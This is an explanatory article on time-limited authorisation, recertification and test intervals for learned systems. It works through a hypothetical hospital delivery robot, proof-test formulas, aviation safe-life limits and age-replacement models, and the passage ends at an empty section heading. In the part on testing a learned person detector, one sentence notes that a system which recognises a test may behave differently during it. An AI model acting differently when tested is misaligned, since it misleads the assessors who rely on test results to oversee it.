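# Time-limited authorisation and recertification of learned systems

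## What is authorised, and how a learned system can change

Under time-limited authorisation, permission to operate a system lapses after a set period or amount of use, or at the next test or restart, unless someone renews it. Aircraft engine parts, pressure vessels and, in many countries, private cars are subject to such limits. These limits were developed for machines whose design stays fixed after approval. A car may return for its yearly test with thinner brake pads, but its brakes work the same way as before. Learned systems, whose behaviour comes at least partly from training on data rather than from written rules, fit that assumption less well. Some keep changing while they operate. Others stay as they were when assessed but still perform worse after a while because their surroundings have changed.

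An imaginary robot carries meals, linen and medicines around a hospital for 2,000 hours a year, or eight hours on each of 250 days. A trained model turns its camera images into steering commands. It has an emergency stop that cuts power to the wheels, motors that wear, and a memory of routes and people that grows with use. The figures are also invented, but robots of this type are in use. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, cite a report by the manufacturer Diligent Robotics that its Moxi robots have made more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries.

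### Certification and authorisation

Certification is an assessor's finding that a system meets stated requirements. Authorisation is permission to operate a stated system for a stated use under stated conditions. A certificate can support an authorisation but does not guarantee it. An assessor might certify that the delivery robot stops short of a person in its path at any speed up to walking pace, but someone still has to decide whether it may carry medicines through a dementia ward at night. Eide and Holt base their proposal on this distinction. Each authorisation would cover one robot, one class of task and one site, so a machine with a single certified profile could have wide permission in a warehouse and narrow permission in a care home. Their paper is a preprint from Wybe Labs, the company promoting the scheme, and they concede that its thresholds lack empirical validation, though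 the distinction between capability and permission does not depend on those thresholds.

Recertification is a fresh assessment on which continued authorisation depends, and the recertification interval is the longest time or amount of use allowed between two assessments. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) describes where repeated assessment fits in ISO/IEC 17000, the general standard for such assessments. Assessors select what to examine and how, determine whether it conforms, review the findings and attest to the result. In most cases they then repeat the assessment to keep the attestation valid, a stage called surveillance. Under a time limit, authorisation ends if nobody repeats the assessment.

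Approval can attach to a design, an individual unit, an operator or an organisation. In aviation, a type certificate covers the design, an airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft, a licence covers the pilot, and further approvals cover the companies that build and maintain aircraft. For the hospital robot, the design is the manufacturer's drawings, software and trained model, the unit is the robot with a particular serial number, the operator is the hospital with its supervising staff, and the organisation is the manufacturer. Independent assessors can already certify an organisation's handling of AI under ISO/IEC 42001, which Brecker and colleagues describe as a management-system standard. For that certificate, they assess how a company runs its AI work rather than how a particular robot behaves.

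One design approval can cover thousands of machines because they are all alike, but this may stop being true once they learn. Two delivery robots may leave the factory with identical software, yet after a year on different wards they hold different memories and may behave differently in the same corridor. The design approval then describes only how they started, so finding out what either robot does now requires examining that robot.

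### What training leaves behind and what operation adds

Training sets a model's parameters. In a neural network, most of these are weights, the numbers by which the network multiplies the signals passing through it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) outlined the process in a March 2024 concept paper. In supervised learning, the algorithm works through labelled examples, uses a cost function to measure the gap between the model's output and the label, and adjusts the parameters to improve the model's accuracy. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, with rewards and penalties in place of labels. No one writes the resulting rule by hand, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026) likewise describes machine-learning models as arising from data analysis without explicit programming.

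Even a narrow task can require a great many parameters. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, studied a network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. It used images from a wing-mounted camera to estimate a taxiing unmanned aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its heading error. An engineer can trace a line of conventional code back to the requirement it serves, but this is impossible for weights, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024).

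An assessor who compares two sets of weights can see that something changed without knowing what the change does. Brecker and colleagues held 25 interviews in 2022 with developers, auditors and researchers who had met this problem in practice. The interviewees reported that assessors cannot foresee which new data will alter a system, and that data which look important may matter little.

Operation can add to a system in three ways:

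- Context is the recent input that a model takes in together with the current one, such as the last few seconds of video or the earlier part of a conversation. It normally disappears at a restart.
- Stored memory consists of records outside the weights that the system reads back later. The robot's memory might hold the fact that one lift is slow after lunch, or that a certain nurse signs for the medicines.
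- New weights come from further training on data from operation.

Together with simple counters, these make up the system's accumulated state, which is everything that its operation leaves behind in it. Restarting the robot would clear the context but would usually leave the memory and the weights unchanged.

### Frozen, gated and online learning

A frozen system does not learn after approval. Under gated learning, the developer keeps training the system but releases what it has learned only in tested versions. Under online learning, the system's behaviour changes as it learns during operation. The FAA distinguishes "learned AI", which is static in use, from "learning AI", which adapts in use. Its "learned" is therefore narrower than "learned system", which covers both. The agency avoided "online" and "offline" because readers might think they referred to an internet connection.

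Gated learning counts as static under the FAA's distinction. A developer may collect data in service and train an updated version, but each version must go through safety assurance, which limits how fast the developer can update. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of a system that learns in the field. Assurance then has to cover the learning itself, and the agency raises "recurrent certification" as a possible requirement of new regulations.

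Online learning creates a difficulty for assurance cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments that developers use to try to convince others that a system is dependable. A developer usually writes the case before deployment, about the system as it then stands. Asaadi and colleagues observe that online learning can make an accepted case invalid. Software could in principle revise the argument continuously, but Asaadi and colleagues prefer to revise it at well-defined points between missions, because its purpose is to persuade people. EASA was stricter in 2024. It left continuous learning outside its guidance and stated that it would not accept such applications "at this stage". In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a proposed new issue of the guidance that covers reinforcement learning. This is separate from continuous learning because reinforcement learning is a training method, and a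 developer can freeze the resulting model before it goes into service.

Eide and Holt propose allowing robots less autonomy the more freely they can learn. On their scale from A0 (a person drives the robot remotely) to A5 (no supervision), frozen and gated systems could reach A4, and robots that learn on site could reach A3. Robots that learn from a fleet's experience could reach only A2, unless each site gates the updates. The ordering is plausible, but the exact levels are Eide and Holt's judgement.

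Memory does not fit neatly into these categories. A draft specification from ISO, the international standards body, on risk management for medical devices distinguishes retraining after a period of use from continuous learning, in which a model modifies its parameters from patient data. That wording links learning to changes in the parameters. The delivery robot's weights could stay fixed for years while its memory grows. If an entry in that memory leads it to take another corridor, or to pass closer to someone it has met often, operation has changed its behaviour. If learning is defined by behaviour, this is online learning. Adding to a log that the control software never reads back would not count, however large the log grew.

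### When the world changes instead

Drift is a change in performance over time, and it can come from the system, the world, or both. Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, used a machine-learning model to predict replacements for out-of-stock goods. Brecker and colleagues describe how the model's accuracy fell suddenly from 93% to 61% in March 2020, because the pandemic had changed what people bought. Freezing a model does not prevent this kind of loss and may make it worse, because a frozen model cannot adapt to new habits.

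The same can happen with images. Covariate shift occurs when a model's inputs follow a different distribution from its training data. Asaadi and colleagues had found in earlier work that the taxiing network was susceptible to unusual images, so they included a detector for them in their calculation. When the detector fires, the calculation stops treating the camera image as a guide to the aircraft's true position. In the hospital, a newly polished floor or a change of lighting could do similar harm without any change to the model's weights. The FAA would have developers of static systems plan from the start for the full range of operating conditions over the product's life, and would handle later departures from that range through existing in-service safety monitoring of aircraft. For the same reason, EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil-aviation heads that September, suggested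 that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment.

Some apparent drift is neither of these. A data scientist told Brecker and colleagues about a health-care system that measured users' steps to detect certain illnesses. It did well in testing, but then gave results so odd for one user that the developers suspected the hardware. The user had a rare illness that alters how a person moves, and the system could not detect it. On that account, the weakness had been there from the start, and the tests had contained no case that could expose it.

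### Hazard rate and the three clocks

Engineers express how risk changes with age through the hazard rate: the chance of failure in the next short period, given survival until now. For a short interval Δ after age t,

h(t) ≈ P(failure between t and t + Δ, given survival to t) ÷ Δ.

Suppose that 100 motors start work together, that 80 are still running at 5,000 hours, and that 4 of those 80 fail in the next 100 hours. The hazard rate at that age is 4/80 per 100 hours, or 0.0005 per hour. Dividing by the original 100 would understate the rate, because 20 of the motors had already stopped running. A rising hazard rate indicates wear. If the rate is constant, a part that has survived is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. Learned software does not have to follow either pattern, because a single update can suddenly raise or lower its hazard rate.

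"Age" in that definition can be measured in calendar time, operating hours, or number of demands, where a demand is an occasion on which someone or something calls on the function. If use is even, the choice hardly matters, because each measure converts into the others. Suppose the hospital buys a second, identical robot as a spare for the crowded emergency department, where it runs for only 200 hours a year but people press its emergency stop far more often.

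| | Main robot | Spare robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hours a year | 2,000 | 200 |
| Emergency-stop presses a year | 10 | 40 |
| Time to reach a 12-month limit | 12 months | 12 months |
| Time to reach a 1,000-hour limit | 6 months | 5 years |
| Time to reach a 20-press limit | 2 years | 6 months |

The main robot is ten times as old as the spare when age is measured in operating hours, but only a quarter as old when it is measured in demands. Eide and Holt would require at least 400 supervised hours at a site before a robot of roughly this kind could leave provisional status. The main robot would reach that total in about ten weeks and the spare in two years, by which time the department around it might have changed considerably.

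The choice of clock therefore depends on what causes the deterioration. Rubber seals deteriorate even in storage, so calendar time suits them. Motors wear with running time, and switch contacts wear with each press. A frozen model's fit to its hospital tends to worsen with calendar time, because the hospital changes whether or not the robot is running. Memory grows with use, though a week among strangers may add more to it than a month on a familiar route. Where there are several causes, a rule can set a limit on each clock and end the authorisation when the first limit is reached.

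### Four reasons for a limit

Four separate reasons can justify putting a time limit on the robot's authorisation. First, a fault may be hidden. The emergency stop could have failed last month, and nobody will find out until someone presses it. Second, parts wear, so the motors become more likely to fail as their running hours increase. Third, the robot accumulates state, so the memory that shapes its behaviour today is larger than the one the assessor examined. Fourth, the evidence is limited, because a few thousand hours without an injury show little about the risk of an accident that should happen less than once in a million hours.

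Each reason justifies a different control. Periodic testing finds the failed emergency stop. An operating-hour limit, the amount of use after which someone must stop, replace or overhaul a part, takes the motors out of service before they become dangerous. A mandatory reset returns some or all of the robot's state to a known earlier condition. Thin evidence justifies an authorisation that covers only as much further use as the record supports, with a new decision once the record has grown. One control cannot replace another, because a monthly test of the emergency stop does not fix a worn motor and a new motor does not change the robot's memory.

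## Setting a test interval for hidden faults

The delivery robot's emergency stop can fail unnoticed, for example if one of its contacts welds shut. A large process plant has hundreds of devices with the same weakness, such as valves that must close if the pressure rises too far. Operators look for hidden faults in these devices with proof tests, under two International Electrotechnical Commission standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and IEC 61511 for the process industry. *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users* (Green and Bell, 2017) quotes the IEC 61511 definition of a proof test as a periodic test that finds dangerous hidden failures, so that a repair can return the system to as-new condition or as close to it as is practical.

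### The average probability of failure on demand

Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. "Dangerous" leaves out faults that merely stop the robot when it could have carried on, and "undetected" leaves out those that its own diagnostics report. If the stop works at time zero and λ is constant, the probability that it has failed by time t is

1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

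where the approximation is good as long as λt stays below about 0.1. The probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero after one test to λT just before the next. Since someone may need the stop at any moment in between, engineers use the average height of that line, the average probability of failure on demand:

PFDavg = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2.

Put another way, a fault arises on average halfway through the interval and then goes unnoticed for the remaining T/2.

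Suppose the robot's stop has a λ of one in a million per hour. The hours are calendar hours, 8,760 a year, because a contact can corrode while the robot is parked. A yearly test gives 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044, which is one failed press in roughly 230. A test every three years gives about 0.013, or one in 76. The standards sort these figures into safety integrity levels. Level 1 runs from 0.1 down to 0.01, level 2 from 0.01 down to 0.001, and levels 3 and 4 are each ten times stricter than the level before. The same button reaches level 2 with a yearly test but only level 1 with a test every three years. In an example from Green and Bell, where λ is 1.6 in a million per hour, the function drops from level 2 to level 1 when the interval goes from one year to two.

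These levels are upper limits. The calculation covers only random hardware failures, and it has to include every part the function needs. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by a cross-industry group, adds up the contributions of the pressure sensors, control logic and shut-off valves in one protective function, and the valves account for three quarters of the total. For the robot, λ would have to cover the button, the wiring and the relay that cuts the power.

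The formula also assumes that people rarely use the device. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) treats the division between low-demand and high-demand functions as a key distinction in IEC 61511, and the usual dividing line is one demand a year. People press the main robot's stop ten times a year, so it is a high-demand function. Multiplying 0.0044 by ten presses gives 0.044 failed presses a year, but the stop develops only 0.0088 faults a year, and each fault can cause only one failed press if staff then take the robot out of service. Green and Bell consider the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour the normal measure for high-demand functions. For a single channel, that frequency is roughly λ, and a yearly test hardly improves it because a press will usually reveal the fault first. The figures below are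 for a stop that people press less than once a year.

### Tests that miss faults

A real test rarely finds everything. Green and Bell give examples from process plants, such as technicians testing outside normal operating conditions, leaving pressure-sensing lines unchecked for blockages, or not confirming that a valve closes fully. Some gaps are unavoidable because a test with a real gas leak or fire would be dangerous. In the hospital, a technician might press the button while the robot stands empty in a workshop. That would show that the relay opens, but not that a fully loaded robot stops in time on a ramp.

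Test coverage, c, is the share of dangerous hidden faults that the test finds. The rest persist until someone replaces or completely overhauls the device after a longer time L, so the average has two parts:

PFDavg ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

If the yearly test finds 70% of the faults in the robot's stop and the rest persist for a ten-year life, the faults it finds contribute 0.003 and those it misses contribute 0.013. The total is about 0.016, which is worse than with a perfect test every three years.

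| Test interval | Faults found | Replacement after | Average probability of failure on demand | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% | – | 0.0044 | 2 |
| 3 years | 100% | – | 0.013 | 1 |
| 1 year | 70% | 10 years | 0.016 | 1 |
| 1 month | 70% | 10 years | 0.013 | 1 |
| 1 year | 90% | 10 years | 0.0083 | 2 |
| 1 year | 70% | 5 years | 0.0096 | 2 |

Testing monthly instead of yearly takes twelve times the work but leaves the stop at level 1, because the second part of the formula does not contain T. A better test or an earlier replacement returns the stop to level 2.

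To estimate coverage, engineers list the ways a device can fail and check which of them the test would reveal. The 61508 Association uses industry failure data to do this for a shut-off valve. The planned test covers failure to close (32% of failures), structural deficiency (24%), delayed operation (11%) and other causes (18%). It doesn't check for internal leakage, which makes up the remaining 15%, so coverage is 85%. When the calculation allows for imperfect tests throughout the valve's safety function, the function's risk reduction factor, the number of demands per failure, falls from 717 to 295.

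### Changing the interval from failure records

The λ in a design calculation usually comes from industry data, and devices at a particular plant may fail more or less often. Hauge and Lundteigen (2008) explain how an operator can adjust the test interval using its own records, in *Guidelines for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase*, a report from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. In one of their examples, a plant has 800 smoke detectors with an assumed λ of 0.8 per million hours. At that rate, it should expect about 11 hidden failures over two years, but it finds 2. The new estimate of λ is 0.14 per million hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.025 to 0.45.

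The operator may consider doubling the test interval if the new estimate is less than half the assumed failure rate and the whole confidence interval lies below that rate. It must halve the test interval if the estimate is more than twice the assumed rate and the whole confidence interval lies above it. The smoke detectors qualify for doubling, but a group of 35 blowdown valves, which release gas in an emergency, does not. The valves had one failure in three years, which gives an estimate of 1.1 in a million per hour against an assumed 2.9, but the confidence interval runs from 0.056 to 5.2 and so includes the assumed rate. For such cases Hauge and Lundteigen offer a second method, which combines the operating record with the assumed rate. It gives 1.6 in a million, which would justify moving from 12 months to 22, and they round this down to 18. No test interval may exceed 36 months, the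 longest gap between maintenance shutdowns on the Norwegian continental shelf.

Those are the 2008 rules. The current edition, SINTEF's *Guideline for follow-up of Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS) in the operating phase* (2023), also presents methods for updating failure rates and test intervals. *New method for updating failure rates and proof test intervals* (2020) adds the option of comparing a plant's experienced probability of failure with the probability its design allows.

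*Procedures for updating test intervals based on experience data* (Vatn, 2024) handles uncertainty with Bayesian statistics. The operator starts with a range of plausible values for λ, narrows it as hours and failures accumulate, and plans with a cautious value; the true rate has about a 70% chance of being lower. At each update, perhaps every three years, the operator reduces the weight of the older data to nine tenths of what it was, because early data are less informative about devices that have since deteriorated. After five updates, the first data have about 59% of their original weight.

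All these methods need records from many devices. With a λ of one in a million per hour, a hospital with one robot would wait 114 years on average for a single fault in the robot's stop, so the manufacturer would have to pool records from a whole fleet. Operators also need more than good records to set the interval. *How to decide the proof test frequency?* (2019), by the safety consultancy Risknowlogy, advises them to follow the law first, then the manufacturer's manual and then the calculation, and to test at the highest frequency that any of them requires. American nuclear operators have more freedom. Under guidance from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2007), they may set most of their test frequencies by a method the regulator has approved, but the test methods stay the same.

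### What testing costs

The formula λT/2 gives its lowest value for constant testing because it leaves out the harm that tests do. If a plant keeps running while a device is out of service for d hours at each test, d/T must be added to the average. The sum λT/2 + d/T is lowest when T = √(2d/λ). For a λ of one in a million per hour and a two-hour test, that is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks, and testing more often than that makes the plant less safe.

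Tests also wear equipment and give people opportunities for mistakes. *Generic Letter 93-05* (1993), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a staff review of the tests that power reactors had to undergo while running. The staff judged most of the tests important but found that less testing could improve safety and reduce equipment degradation. NRC inspection guidance classes failure to realign equipment after a test as a test-related failure.

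The petrol depot at Buncefield in England had a switch with this vulnerability. On the night of 10 December 2005 a tank there was filling with petrol. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield* records that the tank had a gauge for the staff to watch and an independent high-level switch that should have shut down operations automatically. Technicians test such switches by raising a lever that simulates a full tank. The British safety regulator HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warns that the switch may not work afterwards unless they return the lever to its position and lock it there with a special padlock. At Buncefield nobody had fitted the padlock. Human Factors 101's *Buncefield 11 December 2005* attributes this to the supplier, who had not explained its importance to the installer, the maintenance contractor or the site operator. The gauge stuck, the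 switch was inoperable, and the tank overflowed and exploded. Testing more often does not reduce the contribution of such mistakes to the average. If one test in 200 leaves the device disabled until the next test, the average rises by 0.005 whatever the interval, which is more than the whole 0.0044 for the robot's stop.

### The same assumptions for a learned component

The λT/2 calculation assumes that the fault rate is known and steady, that the test's coverage is known, that repair makes the device as good as new, and that testing leaves the device unchanged. Suppose the robot also has a learned person detector that stops it when someone is in its path, and the hospital periodically tests the detector with staged scenes.

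A switch works until it breaks, and λ is the rate at which switches break. A frozen detector may never break in this way. If it cannot recognise a person lying on the floor, it could not do so on the day of approval, so the chance of a miss does not start at zero after each test and then grow. Repeating a test that did not expose the weakness the first time will not help. The surroundings do change over time, though, and a manufacturer can estimate how often such changes disable the detector. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same frozen detector, and in one year new lighting or flooring leaves it unable to see people at five of them. The rate is about 0.05 per hospital per year. If the tests catch every such case, the average probability that a hospital's detector has an undetected fault of this kind is about 0.025 with a yearly test and 0.006 with a quarterly one. This calculation holds only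 if the changes occur at a steady rate and independently of one another. A single event like the pandemic that upset Instacart's model in March 2020 could disable the detector at all 100 hospitals together.

Learning makes the rate harder to estimate. Hauge and Lundteigen tell operators to discard records from before a redesign, and they treat every software modification as a modification of the safety system. By that standard, each release of a gated system starts a new record. If λ is one fault per million hours, a fleet of 1,000 robots with monthly releases would average less than one fault per release, too few to revise the estimate. Under online learning the robots also become different from one another, whereas Green and Bell want failure data from many examples of the same device in the same conditions. Vatn's method of gradually discounting old data suits slow deterioration better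 than the sudden changes that updates can cause. The first assumption is therefore usable for a frozen detector in fairly stable surroundings, but it fails for one that learns online.

Coverage is harder to establish for the detector than for the valve, because conditions such as glare, crouching, wheelchairs and mirrored doors can combine in too many ways for anyone to list every possible failure. Testers can still plant faults, for example by dimming a corridor or smearing the lens, and count how many the test catches. They can also compare the test's results with the faults discovered in use. If 20 faults came to light in a year and the test had found 14 of them, coverage was at most about 70%, since the count omits faults that nobody has yet found. Each scene also needs many repetitions because a detector, unlike a switch that either opens or does not, may see a person nine times and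 miss them the tenth. These methods estimate coverage only for known kinds of fault, but the second part of the imperfect-test formula, which dominated the figures for the emergency stop, depends on the unknown ones.

Software is in one respect easier than metal to restore to as-new condition, because a technician can reload the approved file and get exactly the detector that the assessor examined. Reloading would fix a corrupted file, but it would also restore every weakness of the original, so it would not fix a fault caused by the hospital's new floor. Retraining on pictures of the new floor might fix that fault, but it produces a different model, which may have lost something that the old one could do. The probability of failure does not return to zero after retraining, and no one knows what it is until the model is assessed again. The assumption that repair restores as-new condition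 therefore fails for faults that need retraining, even if the detector is frozen between releases.

The last assumption holds better for a frozen detector without memory than for most hardware, because viewing a thousand test scenes does not wear the detector out. It fails if the robot stores test data or trains on it. A hospital can check for this by comparing the robot's memory and weights before and after the test. If they differ, the test result describes the robot as it was before the change. A system that recognises a test may also behave differently during it.

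## Setting an operating-hour limit for wear

The formula for the emergency stop used a constant failure rate λ, so a stop that passed its test counted as good as new, whatever its age. Motors wear, so a motor in the delivery robot can pass an inspection and still be closer to failure than it was a year earlier. Operators therefore replace such parts at an operating-hour limit, while they still work. If a failure could kill someone, engineers set the limit so that almost no part fails before reaching it. If a failure only costs money, they look for the limit that minimises the total cost of failures and replacements.

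### Safe-life limits in aviation

Fatigue is the gradual cracking of metal under repeated loads, each too small to break the part at once. Every gust and landing puts such loads on an aircraft's wing. The FAA's *Fatigue, Fail-Safe, and Damage Tolerance Evaluation of Metallic Structure* (2005), a guide for small aeroplanes, defines a structure's safe life as the number of flights, landings or flight hours during which cracking is unlikely to reduce the structure's strength below its design value. Any detectable crack counts as a failure, because the manufacturer has usually not shown how fast a crack would grow.

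The manufacturer first estimates the loads that the aircraft will meet in service. It then applies them to a full-size wing or airframe in a test rig until a crack appears, and calculates

safe life = mean test life ÷ scatter factor.

Fatigue lives spread out more evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the mean is the average of the logarithms, converted back to hours. If two wings last 100,000 and 200,000 hours, their mean test life is about 141,000 hours rather than 150,000. The scatter factor allows for the differences between structures built to the same drawings:

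scatter factor = 10^(3.511 × σ × √((n + 1)/n)).

Here n is the number of specimens and σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of fatigue life. The figure 3.511 gives each part a 99.9777% chance of reaching its limit without a detectable crack, so about one part in 4,500 would crack early. For aluminium structures σ is 0.14, and the factor is 4.96 with one specimen, 4.00 with two and 3.54 with four. The two wings would therefore have a safe life of about 35,000 hours. Fatigue life varies more in titanium, where σ is 0.20 and a single specimen would need a factor of 9.8. These values of σ come from historical data because testing enough full-size wings to estimate it would cost too much.

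The factor is larger when the evidence is weaker. The FAA multiplies it by 1.5 if the manufacturer tests components instead of the whole structure, and expects a factor of at least 8 for an aluminium structure that the manufacturer has only analysed. One reason is that a 1% increase in stress can shorten fatigue life by more than 5%.

An aircraft can enter service before the manufacturer finishes the test. The FAA can approve a small aeroplane with the safe life that the test has supported so far and extend that life later. US rules for large aeroplanes limit each aircraft to half the number of cycles on the test article until the test is complete.

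### The Air Tractor wing

Air Tractor, a Texan manufacturer of crop-spraying aircraft, had to revise its limits after an accident. FlightGlobal reported that a wing had come off an AT-502A in flight because of fatigue cracks in the lower spar cap, a strip of metal along the bottom of the wing's main beam. The FAA ordered immediate inspections of aircraft with more than 3,000 or 4,000 hours, depending on the model. Air Tractor recalculated the fatigue life and, according to the FAA (2002), also received reports of cracks in aircraft that had not yet reached their published safe life.

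In March 2005 Air Tractor began a new test on a strengthened design. The company describes a rig that held two full-size wings upside down, with a brace supporting one while a hydraulic cylinder pushed on the other, reproducing forces recorded during spraying flights. The rig ran day and night for about five months, until a crack in a wing attachment block ended the test at 41,364 simulated flight hours. After applying a scatter factor, the company obtained approval for a safe life of 9,800 hours, which is just under a quarter of the hours tested and roughly 20 years of typical work.

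The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Air Tractor, Inc.* (2006) set spar cap limits of 1,650 to 9,800 hours. The limit for the AT-502A was 1,650 hours, little more than half the age at which the emergency inspections had started. Limits varied even within the AT-502B model, from 1,650 hours for many early aircraft to 9,800 for the newest, because Air Tractor had changed the design and manufacture of the joint where the wings meet.

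Owners had to write the limit in the aircraft's logbook within 10 flying hours, and a mechanic had to replace the spar cap when the aircraft reached the limit. Aircraft already over the limit, or within 50 hours of it, could fly another 50 hours before the replacement. The FAA estimated the cost at $36,820 per aircraft. For certain aircraft, the owner could extend the limit through a programme of inspections and modifications. Each hour flown with winglets, upturned tips that some owners had added to the wings, counted as more than an hour towards the limit. With a usage factor of 1.2, 500 hours with winglets used up 600 hours of the spar cap's life.

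On large aeroplanes, manufacturers usually rely on inspections that find cracks while the structure can still carry its load, though the FAA accepts a safe-life evaluation in some cases. Landing gear is the main example, because cracks spread quickly through its high-strength alloys. *Certification of machine learning algorithms for safe-life assessment of landing gear* (El Mir and Perinpanayagam, 2022) gives typical design lives of 50,000 cycles for short-haul aircraft and 25,000 for long-haul. Maintenance staff remove the part at its limit even if it shows no cracks, then scrap it or sometimes move it to an aircraft with lighter loads, where it can last longer. El Mir and Perinpanayagam expect most landing gear to meet lighter loads than the calculation assumes, so a fixed limit wastes many parts that could have served longer. Sensors that record the actual loads could justify extending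 the limit.

### The cheapest age for replacement

The mathematicians Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan gave the standard account of the economic choice in the 1960s. In their age-replacement model, the operator replaces a part when it fails or when it reaches age T, whichever comes first. Let S(t) be the probability that a new part survives to age t, and F(t) = 1 − S(t) the probability that it has failed by then. If a failure costs Cf and a planned replacement costs Cp, the long-run cost per hour is

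C(T) = [Cf F(T) + Cp S(T)] ÷ ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt.

The numerator is the average cost of ending one part's service, and the denominator is the average number of hours it serves. Setting the slope of C(T) to zero gives a condition for the best limit:

h(T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt − F(T) = Cp ÷ (Cf − Cp),

where h is the hazard rate. The left side starts at zero, and its slope is the slope of the hazard rate multiplied by ∫₀ᵀ S(t) dt. It therefore grows only while the hazard rate is rising. With a constant hazard rate it stays at zero and never reaches the positive number on the right, so there is no best limit and the operator should wait for the part to fail. Fox (1965), in *An Adaptive Age Replacement Policy*, accordingly states two requirements for replacement by age: a failure must cost more than a planned replacement, and the failure rate must be strictly increasing. Even then, the rate has to rise far enough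 for the two sides to meet.

The Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/scale)^shape), can describe all three patterns. Its hazard rate falls if the shape is below 1, stays constant if it is 1, and rises if it is above 1. Suppose the robot's motors have shape 2 and scale 1,000 hours, and a failure costs ten times as much as a planned replacement because it strands a trolley of medicines. The hazard rate is then t/500,000 per hour, and the right side of the condition is 1/9. The solution is T ≈ 336, or about 340 hours. The costs below are in units of one planned replacement.

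| Limit | Motors that reach it | Failures per 1,000 hours | Cost per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 99% | 0.10 | 10.9 |
| 200 hours | 96% | 0.20 | 6.9 |
| 340 hours | 89% | 0.33 | 6.1 |
| 500 hours | 78% | 0.48 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 0.85 | 9.0 |
| None | – | 1.13 | 11.3 |

Raising the limit to 500 hours would cost the hospital only 7% more, whereas a 100-hour limit would cost almost as much as having none. At the cheapest limit, 11% of motors still fail in service, which would be unacceptable for a wing. The hospital would have to replace these motors every 15 hours to give them the FAA's 99.9777% chance of reaching their limit. Safe-life limits are practical for spar caps because their lives vary much less than the motors' do.

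If the shape is 1, replacing the motors at 340 hours raises the cost from 10.0 to 12.5 per 1,000 hours, because the hospital pays for new motors that are no less likely to fail than the old ones. If the shape is 0.5, the cost rises from 5.0 to 21.4, because each replacement swaps a motor that has survived its early hours, when failure is most likely, for a new one. Denardo and Fox (1966), in *Nonoptimality of Planned Replacement in Intervals of Decreasing Failure Rate*, proved that the best age for planned replacement is never one at which the failure rate is falling.

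The result depends on what a repair does and how the part deteriorates. The basic model assumes that every failed part is replaced with a new one. *Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair* considers repairs that get a part running again but leave it as worn as before, and finds that planned replacement should then come no later than in the basic model. For ageing infrastructure, *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) compares two deterioration models, which give best replacement ages of 45 and 59 years. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) uses Barlow and Proschan's formula but notes that operators often replace computing hardware because newer equipment does more work per watt, rather than because of wear.

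### What airlines found about age limits

Airlines once assumed that nearly all equipment wore out and that more frequent overhauls made it safer. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines challenged this in a 1978 study for the US Department of Defense. As United lengthened the time between overhauls, its engineers had checked reliability by plotting the hazard rate against age for many kinds of aircraft component. The curves fell into six patterns.

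| Hazard rate as the item ages | Share of items |
|---|---|
| High at first, then low, then rising sharply (the "bathtub curve") | 4% |
| Constant or slowly rising, then rising sharply | 2% |
| Slowly rising, with no clear wear-out age | 5% |
| Low when new, then climbing quickly to a constant level | 7% |
| Constant throughout | 14% |
| High at first, then constant or very slowly rising | 68% |

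The last three patterns account for 89% of the items, none of which could benefit from an age limit. Only the 6% in the first two patterns had a distinct wear-out age. These were mostly simple items such as tyres, brake pads, compressor blades and structural parts. A complex item can fail in many ways, each with its own typical age, so its failures seldom cluster at one age. WBDG, an online guide for the building industry, quotes Nowlan and Heap's conclusion that a policy based only on a maximum operating age would have little or no effect on the failure rate.

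Even where failures became more likely with age, an operating-hour limit could bring little gain. The hazard rate of one jet engine, the Pratt & Whitney JT8D-7, rose slowly with age. With no limit, United would have had 552 failed engines to repair per million operating hours. A 2,000-hour limit would have cut that to 416 but added 302 overhauls of working engines. Nowlan and Heap calculated that the limit would save money only if overhauling a working engine cost less than about 45% as much as repairing a failed one, leaving aside the cost of disrupted flights.

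Overhaul can also make equipment less reliable. In the bathtub pattern and the most common pattern, the hazard rate is high just after manufacture or overhaul, when defective new parts and assembly mistakes cause failures. Suppose a gearbox has a hazard rate of 0.5 per 1,000 hours for its first 100 hours and 0.1 per 1,000 hours afterwards. Without overhauls, it will eventually average about 0.1 failures per 1,000 hours. An overhaul every 1,000 hours repeats the high-hazard first 100 hours and raises the average to about 0.14.

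The 89% is a share of the kinds of item at one airline, not weighted by how dangerous their failures are. It probably also understates wear in parts with safe-life limits, because those parts leave service before wear can show in the records. Nowlan and Heap kept such limits for parts like turbine disks, whose failure could destroy an aircraft. They objected to overhauling a whole engine because of its age.

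### When experience acts like wear

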